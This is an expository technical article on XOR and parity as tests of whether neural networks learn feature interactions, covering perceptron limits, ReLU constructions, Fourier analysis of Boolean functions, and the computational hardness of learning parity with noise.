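# XOR and parity as tests of whether neural networks learn feature interactions

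## What are XOR and parity, and why do they isolate feature interactions?

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is a function of two yes-or-no inputs whose output is yes when exactly one of the inputs is yes. Parity extends it to any number of inputs, with an output of 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Since the 1960s, researchers have used both to test what neural networks can compute and what they can learn from examples. They are useful for this because, when the inputs are independent fair coin flips, even knowing all but one of them gives no information about the output. A model that predicts the output reliably must therefore combine all the inputs. Statisticians call this kind of joint dependence an interaction between features.

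### Definitions

The parity of k bits b1, …, bk, each 0 or 1, is b1 ⊕ b2 ⊕ … ⊕ bk, where ⊕ is addition with the rule 1 + 1 = 0. Theoretical papers mostly use the values +1 and -1 instead. The substitution x = 1 - 2b turns 0 into +1 and 1 into -1. Each 1 then contributes a factor of -1, so parity becomes the product y = x1·x2·…·xk. XOR is the two-input case, x1·x2.

In the (n,k)-parity problem, the label is the product of k fixed, unknown inputs out of n. These k are the relevant inputs, and the others, which make up most of the n, are irrelevant. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a light bulb controlled by k out of n switches. Flipping any one of the k toggles the bulb, whatever the position of the others, and the remaining n - k switches do nothing. The learner sees m random settings of all n switches, each with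 the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which switches control it. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of relevant inputs.

Most of this work uses a two-layer ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, which is a neural network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise: max(0, w·x + b). The network then takes a weighted sum of the units' outputs, and the sign of that sum is its prediction. The number of hidden units, r, is the width.

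Training usually means gradient descent, starting from small random weights. The training program measures the average error on a batch of examples, computes how that error would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. A method's sample complexity is the number of training examples it needs to reach a given accuracy.

### One threshold cannot compute XOR

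Without a hidden layer, such a network reduces to a linear threshold: it outputs 1 when a·b1 + c·b2 > t, for some weights a and c and some threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a rule of this form computed XOR. The four input patterns would impose four conditions:

- inputs 0, 0 (output 0): 0 ≤ t
- inputs 1, 0 (output 1): a > t
- inputs 0, 1 (output 1): c > t
- inputs 1, 1 (output 0): a + c ≤ t

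Adding the two middle conditions gives a + c > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + c > t, which contradicts the last line. Geometrically, the four patterns are the corners of a square. Each output value occupies two opposite corners, so no straight line separates the two values. Of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, only XOR and its complement, "b1 equals b2", cannot be separated by a straight line.

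Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, wrote similar inequalities for the complement and then proved a far more general result. They studied the perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt had introduced in the late 1950s. Their version computes a fixed set of simple features of the input and compares their weighted sum with a threshold. Learning adjusts only the weights. They defined the order of a function as the smallest number q such that a perceptron can compute the function from features that each depend on at most q inputs. AND and OR have order 1 for any number of inputs, XOR has order 2, and parity on n inputs has order n.

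The proof uses the fact that parity does not change when the inputs swap places. We can therefore average the weights over all rearrangements of the inputs, after which the weighted sum depends only on c, the number of inputs that are 1. If every feature depends on at most q inputs, the sum is a polynomial in c of degree at most q. To compute parity, it must be zero or negative at c = 0, positive at c = 1, zero or negative again at c = 2, and so on up to c = n. A polynomial that alternates this way n times has degree at least n, so at least one feature must depend on all n inputs. Minsky and Papert added that if the features are ANDs of inputs, the machine needs all of them, and the average weight on an AND of j inputs must exceed 2^j in size for the sums on odd and even patterns to stay two units apart. For twenty inputs, that means about a million features and weights as large as a million.

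The theorem became well known through *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Minsky and Papert saw little chance of good coming from "giving a high-order problem to a quasi-universal perceptron" whose features nobody had chosen for the task. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Papert later objected, in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert site, that the book had demonstrated only serious limits of one-layer perceptrons. His objection is fair as far as the mathematics goes, because the parity theorem concerns features that are fixed in advance and depend on only part of the input. It leaves open what happens when the features can change.

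### Trained hidden layers

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, credit Minsky and Papert with knowing that a layer of hidden units makes any such mapping possible. The field lacked a dependable rule for training the hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues proposed back-propagation, which computes the gradient for every weight by passing error signals backwards from the output. XOR was the first problem on which they reported results.

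One of their networks, with a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output, solved XOR after 558 passes through the four patterns. Training failed only twice in hundreds of runs. Both times, a network with two hidden units and no direct connections ended at the same set of weights, with its output stuck at 0.5 for two of the four patterns. They then trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs. A network with four hidden units solved the four-input case after 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen patterns, and its solution was easy to interpret. Without any built-in counting, it had learned to switch on as many hidden units as there were zeros in the input, and output weights of alternating sign converted that count into odd or even. In a shorter account the following year, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and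 Williams (1986) said the method differed from perceptron learning in its ability to create useful new features.

The parity result countered the pessimism about learning, but only in a narrow setting. The hidden units were smooth logistic units, not ReLUs. More importantly, every input was relevant, and the training data for the four-input problem contained all sixteen possible patterns, so the experiment could not show whether the network would classify an unseen pattern correctly.

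### Every function is a weighted sum of parities

For n inputs that are each +1 or -1, and any set S of them, let the parity χ_S(x) be the product of the inputs in S, with the empty set giving the constant 1. There are 2^n of these parities, and any two different ones are uncorrelated, or orthogonal, over uniform inputs. The product of χ_S and χ_T reduces to the product of the inputs that are in exactly one of the two sets, because each input in both contributes x·x = 1. If S and T are the same set, the product is always 1. If they differ, it averages to 0, since each remaining input is +1 half the time, independently of the others.

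A function of n such inputs is just a list of 2^n output values, and 2^n mutually orthogonal lists are enough to build any other list in exactly one way. This is the first theorem in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of workshop notes:

f(x) = sum over all sets S of f̂(S)·χ_S(x), where f̂(S) is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x).

The Fourier coefficient f̂(S) is the correlation between f and the parity of the inputs in S. The degree of f is the size of the largest set with a nonzero coefficient. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) gives this definition as background for its analysis of transformers.

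The expansion makes the difference between AND and XOR visible. With +1 standing for "true", the expression (1 + x1)(1 + x2)/4 equals 1 when both inputs are true and 0 otherwise. Multiplied out, it is

AND = 1/4 + x1/4 + x2/4 + x1·x2/4.

There is an interaction term, x1·x2/4, but each input also appears by itself with the same weight. OR is similar. *Reliability of decisions based on tests* (2020) calculates the coefficients for the larger of two +1/-1 inputs, which is OR under this convention, as 1/2 on each input and -1/2 on the pair. Reversing the convention, so that -1 means "true", changes the sign of some coefficients but makes none of them zero. For XOR, the whole expansion is x1·x2, with no constant or first-order terms.

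A learner that uses only x1 predicts AND correctly in three of the four cases, and a single threshold on x1 + x2 gets all four. A perfect score on AND is therefore no evidence that a model has learned how the two inputs interact. On XOR, using x1 alone gives 50 percent accuracy, but a single threshold can reach 75 percent by computing OR, which differs from XOR only when both inputs are 1. A model can therefore score 75 percent on two-input XOR without a useful hidden layer.

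Three inputs show the general pattern. The table lists all eight combinations, the three pairwise products, and the label y = x1·x2·x3.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1·x2 | x1·x3 | x2·x3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 |
| -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | -1 | +1 |
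| -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | -1 | -1 | +1 |
| -1 | -1 | -1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | -1 |

Every column contains four +1s and four -1s, so it sums to zero. The correlation of x1 with the label is therefore the average of x1·y over the rows. Since x1·x1 = 1, this product equals x2·x3, which is already a column in the table and sums to zero. Similarly, multiplying the pair x1·x2 by y leaves x3, which also sums to zero. The other four cases work the same way, so all three single inputs and all three pairs have zero correlation with the label.

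The table supports the stronger conclusion that no rule using only two of the three inputs, however complicated, does better than a coin flip. For any fixed values of x1 and x2, two rows remain, one with label +1 and one with label -1, and the same holds for any other pair. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) note in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that someone who guesses the set of relevant inputs in an (n,k)-parity problem and checks its parity against the labels cannot tell which members of the guess are right until the entire set is right. When three inputs are relevant, a guess that includes only two of them matches the labels no better than a guess that includes none.

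Parity and its negation are the only two-valued functions of k inputs with this property, because if the coefficients of all smaller sets are zero, the only term left in the expansion is the parity of all k inputs. Parity's interaction order, the number of inputs that one must consider together before they carry any information about the label, is k, the highest possible. This assumes uniform, independent inputs. If some inputs favour one value, single inputs can correlate with the label.

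### Variants in use

The standard version, which Barak and colleagues and Edelman and colleagues study, has Boolean inputs, some of them irrelevant, and is still widely used. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) uses three-input parity as its synthetic target, with hidden variables rather than directly visible inputs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares plain layered networks with transformers and uses parity to control difficulty. Each feature in its data is a noisy parity over half the bits of a string, and a longer string makes the feature harder to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) adds a misleading simpler feature to XOR and tracks what a two-layer ReLU network learns first.

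A second version uses continuous inputs. In *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks*, Guo and Barbu (2020) draw each input uniformly from the interval between -1 and 1 and set the label according to whether the product of the first k inputs is positive. They had in mind fields such as bioinformatics, where a researcher with limited data may want to know which few genes jointly predict a disease. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so this is still parity, and knowing fewer than k of these inputs still gives no information about the label. But the network now also has to ignore magnitudes. An input of 0.01 has the same effect on the label as an input of 0.9, and a tiny change to the smaller input can make it negative and flip the label.

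The XOR-cluster version replaces the corners of the square with clouds of points. In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) take two perpendicular vectors μ1 and μ2 of equal length in a high-dimensional space. Points with label +1 come from Gaussian clouds around μ1 and -μ1, and points with label -1 come from clouds around μ2 and -μ2. With μ1 = (1, 1) and μ2 = (1, -1), the four centres are exactly the four XOR patterns. Unlike in the square version, the relevant directions need not line up with individual inputs, and random variation surrounds each pattern. Xu and colleagues also flip a constant fraction of the labels. "Learns XOR" can refer to any version of the task, and results for one version may not hold for another.

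### Three questions that a parity test can answer

A claim that a network "can" or "cannot" do parity may concern whether any setting of the weights computes the function, whether training finds such a setting, or whether it does so from few examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls these expressive capacity, optimization and generalization, and includes them among the organising questions of deep learning theory.

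Representation is the easiest of these to settle, since it needs only a construction. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) proves that n hidden ReLU units are enough for parity on n bits. A construction does not guarantee that training will succeed, as *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows for a tree of small multiplication tables rather than a ReLU network. The tree represents parity on n bits with n - 1 nodes, each of which outputs the XOR of two incoming bits. For minimum-norm solutions, the theory also rules out poor local minima that trap gradient descent, which people usually blame when training fails. Yet gradient descent cannot learn the class of parities in any polynomial number of steps.

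A learning method's sample complexity can be much higher than the number of examples that determine the answer. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,599 wrong sets of relevant inputs, and each random example contradicts any given one with probability one half. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong sets still consistent with the data is about 0.02, so checking every set almost always finds the right one. Whether a network trained by gradient descent can learn from anywhere near that few examples must be proved or measured.

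A network can also fit its training data without learning the interaction. In the cluster setting, Xu and colleagues prove that after a single step of gradient descent a two-layer ReLU network can fit every training point, including those with flipped labels, while its error on new points stays close to 50 percent. At that stage the network is approximately a linear classifier, which can memorise the sample because the data has so many dimensions that the points are nearly perpendicular to one another. With further steps the hidden units turn towards ±μ1 and ±μ2, and the error on new points falls almost to zero while training accuracy stays at 100 percent.

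## How many ReLU units are needed to represent parity?

A hidden layer with as many ReLU units as there are relevant inputs is enough to represent parity on bits, and the weights are simple enough to write out by hand.

### Two units for XOR

A single ReLU unit cannot compute XOR. Suppose max(0, v·b1 + w·b2 + c) equalled b1 ⊕ b2 for all four input patterns. Inputs 0, 0 must give 0, so c is at most 0. Inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 must each give 1, so v + c = 1 and w + c = 1. Inputs 1, 1 then give v + w + c = 2 - c, which is at least 2, but their XOR is 0. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) use this argument in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* to rule out a single unit for parity on two or more bits. Adding an output weight and a threshold after the unit does not help. The unit's output never falls as its weighted sum rises,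 so a threshold on the output can at best divide the patterns by a straight line, and no straight line separates the two values of XOR.

Two units are enough:

b1 ⊕ b2 = ReLU(b1 + b2) - 2·ReLU(b1 + b2 - 1)

| b1 | b2 | ReLU(b1 + b2) | 2·ReLU(b1 + b2 - 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first unit counts the ones. The second stays at zero unless both inputs are 1; when they are, its output cancels the count. Since the count is never negative, the first unit leaves it unchanged, so direct connections from the inputs to the output could replace that unit. This is why Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams could solve XOR with one hidden unit after adding such connections.

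### k units for k bits

Let s be the number of ones among the k relevant bits. Parity depends only on s, and its graph against s is a zigzag: 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A ReLU unit that takes s as its input adds one bend to a graph, so k units can build the zigzag bend by bend:

parity = ReLU(s) - 2·ReLU(s - 1) + 2·ReLU(s - 2) - … ± 2·ReLU(s - k + 1)

The first unit gives the graph a slope of 1. From s = 1 onwards the next unit changes the slope by -2, so the graph falls, and from s = 2 onwards the one after that changes it by +2, so it rises again. With k = 4 the terms are:

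| s | ReLU(s) | -2·ReLU(s - 1) | +2·ReLU(s - 2) | -2·ReLU(s - 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | -4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | -6 | 4 | -2 | 0 |

In an (n,k)-parity problem, each hidden unit has weight 1 on the k relevant inputs and weight 0 on the other n - k, so the width is k however large n is. Inputs of +1 and -1 need no extra units, because substituting b = (1 - x)/2 only rescales the weights and shifts the constants.

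*Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* proves that N hidden units are enough for N bits. The proof gives every unit weight 1 on every input and spaces the constants so that one more unit switches on each time the sum of the inputs rises to its next possible value. The N + 1 possible sums give N + 1 linear equations for the N output weights and the output constant. These equations have exactly one solution, whatever labels the sums are given. The same hidden layer can therefore represent any function of the number of ones, such as a majority vote, and parity is no harder for it than the others. For fewer bits, setting the extra units' weights to zero removes them.

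Several earlier constructions were larger. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) uses one unit for each of the 2^k patterns of the relevant inputs, and then finds networks with six and with four units for k = 3. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) uses three units to produce a small spike at each even value of the sum s, or about 3k/2 units in total. *Lower bounds over Boolean inputs for deep neural networks with ReLU gates* (2017) uses k + 1 units. It relies on the result in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) that a function of one variable made of p straight pieces, with a flat piece at one end, takes p - 1 units. The extra unit flattens the graph beyond s = k, where there are no inputs. For k = 20, the three general constructions need 1,048,576 units, about 30 units and 21 units, respectively.

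### Is k the minimum?

One ReLU unit cannot represent XOR, so two is the minimum. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, cite this as the best-known example of a function that requires a network of a certain size. For parity of more than two bits, the minimum depends on the type of unit. Fung and Li (2001), in *Minimal Feedforward Parity Networks Using Threshold Gates*, studied threshold units, which output only 0 or 1. They proved that k-bit parity needs at least k hidden units for k up to four, in a network with one hidden layer and no direct connections from inputs to output. For any number of bits, Paturi and Saks gave an almost optimal lower bound on the number of connections in a two-layer threshold circuit for parity, provided that its weights grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of bits.

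Neither bound automatically applies to ReLU networks. *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks* (2015) shows that a threshold network can need exponentially more units than a ReLU network for the same task.

If every unit takes s as its input with a positive weight, the minimum is k ReLU units. All the units are off when s is low enough, so the graph of the output starts flat. To tell odd counts from even ones, the graph must rise between 0 and 1, fall between 1 and 2, and keep alternating up to k. The slope must therefore change at least k times, and each unit can change it at most once.

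If some units may have a negative weight on s, the claim is false. Three ReLU units compute the parity of four bits:

6 - 2·ReLU(3 - s) - ReLU(3s - 2) + 2·ReLU(s - 2)

- s = 0: 6 - 6 - 0 + 0 = 0
- s = 1: 6 - 4 - 1 + 0 = 1
- s = 2: 6 - 2 - 4 + 0 = 0
- s = 3: 6 - 0 - 7 + 2 = 1
- s = 4: 6 - 0 - 10 + 4 = 0

This is one unit fewer than Fung and Li's minimum for threshold units. The reduction is possible because ReLU(3 - s) is active at low counts, so the graph no longer starts flat. The reduction cannot exceed one unit, because a zigzag through k + 1 points still has at least k - 1 bends.

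Units could also weight the relevant inputs unequally, in which case counting bends along s gives no lower bound. Minsky and Papert's method of averaging over all rearrangements of the inputs doesn't give one either, because averaging a small network this way produces a much larger one. It is safe to say only that k ReLU units always suffice, and that fewer suffice for some k.

### Depth in place of width

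Adding layers allows a network to represent parity with very few units per layer. Ghoukasian and Kratsios give a network for k-bit parity with at most two units in any layer, based on a triangle-shaped function that works like folding a strip of paper.

Let 2^m be the smallest power of two that is at least k, and mark s, the number of bits equal to 1, on a strip running from 0 to 2^m. Folding the strip at its midpoint halves its length. A count in the lower half stays where it is, and a count in the upper half becomes 2^m - s. Because 2^m is even, the fold doesn't change whether the count is odd or even. After m folds, the strip runs from 0 to 1 and the remaining count is the parity. For example, if k = 13 and all 13 bits are 1, the count starts at 13 and the four folds give 3, 3, 1 and 1.

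A fold on a count z, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the function 2·ReLU(z) - 4·ReLU(z - 1/2), which rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint and returns to 0. Each fold uses a layer of two units followed by a layer of one, so the network for k bits has 2·⌈log2 k⌉ layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 1,000 bits, that is 20 layers with 30 units in total, compared with 1,000 units in a single layer.

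Adding depth does not always reduce the width a network needs. Ghoukasian and Kratsios also consider splitting the bits into groups, computing the parity of each group, and then computing the parity of the results. The groups' subnetworks run in parallel, and their first layers still have k units in total. Each subnetwork is small, but the total number of units in the network can increase.

### Weight size and precision

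The k-unit formula needs only small weights. Its output weights are 1, 2 or -2, its input weights are 1, and its constants are no larger than k - 1 in size. For 20 bits, it has 20 units and no number above 19 in size, far less than Minsky and Papert's machine built from ANDs needed. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) shows that k + 1 units suffice with a norm over all parameters (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most 6·k^(3/2).

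The size of the output weights, however, depends on where the bends lie. If they lie at the possible counts, the weights stay at 2 or below. *Complexity Matters* (2024) places them halfway between the possible sums of +1/-1 inputs and states that the output weights then have norm at most √k. This bound cannot hold for the constants the paper lists. With k = 2, the only solution has output weights 1, -4 and 8, whose norm is 9, and the weights keep growing with k.

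The formula also needs little numerical precision. When all k bits are 1, the sizes of its terms add up to k², and the terms cancel to leave 0 or 1. A relative error of 1/(2k²) in every term could therefore shift the output by as much as one half, making it ambiguous. For k = 20, that error is one part in 800, which corresponds to about ten binary digits of precision.

Far more width or precision is needed when the relevant inputs are unknown. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, October 2026) quantifies the difference. It measures a hidden layer by its effective width, roughly the number of independent functions needed to approximate all the units' outputs to a given accuracy, so near-duplicate units count only once. In the paper's model, the learner receives the gradient for each first-layer weight with an error of up to τ, and it cannot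 change the hidden layer if every gradient it receives is zero.

For fixed k, they prove that the initial effective width must be about n^(k-1)·τ², up to logarithmic factors, before the gradients contain any information about the target. Effective width here is computed after replacing the first-layer weights with their absolute values. Their bound for the original signed weights is lower by a factor of n, and they do not know whether the gap is real. When τ is as small as n^(-(k-1)/2), a number of units proportional to k is enough to identify the relevant inputs, but when τ is fixed, the width must grow as n^(k-1).

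Training time matters because averaging a gradient over N fresh examples reduces its error to about 1/√N, so the effective width times the number of examples must reach about n^(k-1). For n = 50 and k = 3, this product is 2,500, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, even though three hidden units can represent the parity function.

The precision result is a theorem for smooth units such as tanh. Extending it to training time is an approximation, because it assumes that the hidden layer barely changes while the evidence accumulates. In experiments with k = 3 and n from 5 to 11, Singh and colleagues found that effective width, summed over training steps, grew roughly as n², which agrees with the prediction, but over a narrow range of n.

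### Continuous inputs

In Guo and Barbu's continuous version of the task, the label is the sign of x1·x2·…·xk. For k = 2, the expression

|x1 + x2| - |x1 - x2|

has the right sign everywhere. The squares of its two terms differ by (x1 + x2)² - (x1 - x2)² = 4·x1·x2, and of two non-negative numbers, the one with the larger square is the larger. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(-z), four ReLU units are enough. The output equals the label times twice the smaller of |x1| and |x2|, so inputs of 0.01 and -0.9 give only -0.02, and points near an axis are easy to get wrong. In their experiments, Guo and Barbu also settled on four hidden units for k = 2, but on 64 for k = 3 and 128 for k = 4 and 5.

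With three relevant inputs, adding them up no longer works, because points such as (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1, -0.3) have the same sum but opposite labels. No network with one hidden layer gets the sign right at every point, whatever its width.

The proof starts from a result about odd functions, those whose output changes sign when every input does. *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2024) shows that the only odd functions a two-layer ReLU network can express without added constants are linear. This is because ReLU(w·x) is half of w·x plus half of |w·x|, and the second part does not change when x becomes -x.

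Adding constants does not help near the origin. In a small enough ball around it, a unit with a nonzero constant is either on throughout or off throughout, so it contributes only a linear term and a constant. If the network's output f(x) had the sign of x1·x2·x3 everywhere, f(x) - f(-x) would have that sign too, because reversing all three inputs reverses the label. Inside the ball, this difference is linear. But the points (1, 1, 1), (1, -1, -1), (-1, 1, -1) and (-1, -1, 1), scaled down to fit in the ball, all have a positive product and add up to zero, so no linear function is positive at all of them. The same limit applies to every larger k, because fixing the extra inputs at 0.5 would turn a network for that k into one for k = 3.

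This rules out perfect accuracy, but a network can still be highly accurate. One hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, so a wide enough network can limit its errors to cases where some relevant input is very close to zero.

A second hidden layer removes the limit. Four ReLU units can compute (|a + b| - |a - b|)/2, which has the sign of a·b and the smaller of |a| and |b| as its absolute value. One such module can therefore combine x1 and x2, and another can combine the result with x3. A tree of these modules represents parity on any k inputs with ⌈log2 k⌉ hidden layers, the widest of which has 2k units.

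In *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved that two hidden layers can exactly reproduce any deeper ReLU network, including these trees. However, the weights may need high precision. For the maximum of n numbers, the function central to the proof, their construction needs weights whose number of binary digits grows polynomially with n, and an earlier lower bound implies that about √n digits are unavoidable.

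When the inputs are bits, a network with 64 hidden units can represent the parity of any subset of up to 64 inputs, whatever the total number of inputs n. Each irrelevant input adds one weight per hidden unit, and these weights can all be zero. If such a network stays at chance on a problem with n = 50 and k = 3, the cause must be the training method or the data, because the network has more than twenty times as many hidden units as the solution needs.

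## Why is parity hard for fixed features and for noisy gradients?

A learner may have enough examples to determine which inputs are relevant and still have no quick way to find them. Each label carries at most one bit of information, and telling apart the 19,600 candidate subsets for n = 50 and k = 3 takes a little over 14 bits, so 15 examples can be enough and 20 random ones almost always are. With n = 100 and k = 5 there are 75,287,520 candidates, or about 26 bits, and 33 random examples leave fewer than 0.01 wrong candidates on average. In general, the number of examples needed grows only as k·log n.

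The number of candidates grows roughly as n^k. A computer can check 75 million subsets quickly. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, about 85 random examples determine the answer, but there are 2.6 × 10^23 candidates, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about eight million years. Theorists call this mismatch between the data and the computation needed an information-computation gap. Edelman and colleagues describe the standard conjecture that any algorithm that tolerates a constant fraction of wrong labels needs about n^(ck) steps for some constant c > 0, which is not much better than trying every subset.

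### Gaussian elimination and label noise

The conjecture includes wrong labels because parity is easy without them. If the inputs are written as bits b1, …, bn, and s_i is 1 when input i is relevant and 0 when it is not, then the label is s1·b1 ⊕ s2·b2 ⊕ … ⊕ sn·bn. Each example therefore gives a linear equation in the unknowns s1, …, sn. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns, works as usual under the rule 1 + 1 = 0. For n = 50, a sample of 60 random examples contains 50 independent equations with probability above 99.9 percent, and solving them takes on the order of n³ = 125,000 elementary operations. The method doesn't search through subsets, so it works just as well for k = 25, even though there are 126 trillion subsets of that size.

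Gaussian elimination fails when labels are noisy, because adding equations also adds their errors. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026) explain in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* that if each label is right with probability 1/2 + ε, the sum of t equations is right with probability 1/2 + (2ε)^t/2. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, so that 2ε = 0.8. A sum of ten equations is then right 55 percent of the time, and a sum of 25 only 50.2 percent of the time. One could instead keep drawing sets of n examples, hoping that all the labels in a set are right. For n = 50 that happens about once in 200 draws, but for n = 500 less than once in 10^22.

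Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, puts the limit of plain elimination at a noise rate of about 1/n, since the method may combine as many as n + 1 equations. In k-XOR, each equation involves only k unknowns and the hidden solution can be anything. The limit also applies to (n,k)-parity, where the equations are dense and the solution has only k ones, because elimination does not use the sparsity of k-XOR's equations.

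The noisy problem has its own name, learning parity with noise. Trying every possible solution takes 2^n steps. In 2000 Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published a somewhat faster algorithm, which adds equations more economically:

- Divide the n inputs into about (log n)/2 blocks.
- Group the examples that agree on the last block, and within each group add one example to all the others. The last block cancels.
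- Repeat with the next block, until what remains is an equation for a single unknown.
- Build many such equations from separate examples and take a majority vote.

Each round doubles the number of original equations in a sum, so the final sums contain only about √n of them. With n = 100 and 10 percent noise, a sum of ten equations still beats chance by five percentage points, while a sum of 100 would beat it by one part in ten billion. The algorithm needs enough examples for many to agree on a whole block, so it uses 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and a similar amount of time. Lyubashevsky later cut the number of examples to slightly more than n, but increased the running time to 2^(O(n/log log n)). According to Kothari and colleagues, these two results were still the best in September 2026, after more than twenty years. Cryptographers have built encryption and message authentication on the assumption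 that no algorithm does much better.

Parity is easier to learn when few inputs are relevant, but the number of relevant inputs, k, still appears in the exponent of the running time. Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024), in *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, give an algorithm that needs about k examples, up to logarithmic factors, and (n/k)^(ωk/3) steps, which matches the best earlier running time. Here ω, the exponent of fast matrix multiplication, is below 2.38, so the exponent in the running time is about 0.8k. As of 2024, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for any k that grows with n. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) shows that even estimating how many inputs are relevant is as hard as finding the parity.

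None of this proves that noisy parity is hard, and the usual kind of evidence is unreliable here. Theorists often prove that a broad family of algorithms fails and take this as a sign that all efficient algorithms fail. Kothari and colleagues studied the related task of certifying that no parity fits a set of random labels much better than chance. They solved it in 2^(O(n/log n)) time, but also proved a lower bound for the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of optimization methods, that theorists would normally take as a sign that the task needs 2^(Ω(n)) time. Bangachev reports that predictions based on low-degree polynomials fail similarly for noisy k-XOR, because known algorithms beat them by using Gaussian elimination, which lies outside that family. Lower bounds for fixed features and for noisy gradients also apply only to particular ways of learning. They hold even when every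 label is correct and Gaussian elimination would find the answer quickly.

### Features chosen in advance

A fixed-feature method predicts with a weighted sum h(x) = w1·φ1(x) + … + wD·φD(x), where the D features φ1, …, φD are fixed before any data arrive and training changes only the weights. We assume every feature lies between -1 and 1 and the weights have norm at most R. We measure error by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - y·h(x)), which is 0 when h(x) has the same sign as the label y and an absolute value of at least 1. Always predicting 0 gives a loss of 1.

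Whatever the features are, some (n,k)-parity defeats them unless D·R² is of order C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k inputs out of n. The proof is short:

- The correlation of h with the parity χ_S is the weighted sum of the features' Fourier coefficients, w1·φ̂1(S) + … + wD·φ̂D(S). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most R times the square root of φ̂1(S)² + … + φ̂D(S)².
- Different parities are orthogonal, so the squared coefficients of a single feature, added up over all sets S, come to the feature's average square, which is at most 1. All D features together have at most D to spread over the C(n,k) candidates.
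- At least one candidate therefore receives no more than D/C(n,k), and the correlation of h with that parity is at most R·√(D/C(n,k)).
- The average hinge loss is at least 1 minus this correlation.

Zero loss on every parity requires D·R² to be at least C(n,k), and a loss of one half requires it to be at least a quarter of that. The bound includes the weight norm because large weights can amplify a weak correlation. For zero loss, D·R² must be at least 19,600 when n = 50 and k = 3, and at least about 75 million when n = 100 and k = 5.

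The hand-built network for three relevant inputs shows how much of this requirement comes from not knowing which inputs matter. If its three ReLU units are rescaled so that none outputs more than 1, and the target is +1 or -1, the output is a constant 1 plus the three units with weights -6, 8 and -4. With the constant counted as a feature, D is 4 and R² is 1 + 36 + 64 + 16 = 117, so D·R² is 468, however large n is. This is far below 19,600 but doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network's features depend on which inputs are relevant.

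Kernel methods use a very large or infinite number of features, but the same counting argument applies to them, with the number of examples in place of the number of features. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of m functions, each measuring similarity to one of the m training inputs. These functions don't depend on the labels, so they are fixed before the learner has any information about the target. A combination of them can match at most a fraction m/C(n,k) of the target's squared length, averaged over the candidate parities. The mean squared error is therefore at least 1 - m/C(n,k) for at least one parity, and keeping it low for every parity requires on the order of n^k examples.

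Edelman and colleagues cite Kamath and colleagues (2020) for this bound and apply it to the neural tangent kernel, which describes a network whose weights hardly move during training. Such a network needs about n^k examples no matter how wide it is or how long it trains. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* points out that a kernel predictor has one term for each training example, so evaluating it takes as much computation as learning it. The ReLU solution, by contrast, needs k units.

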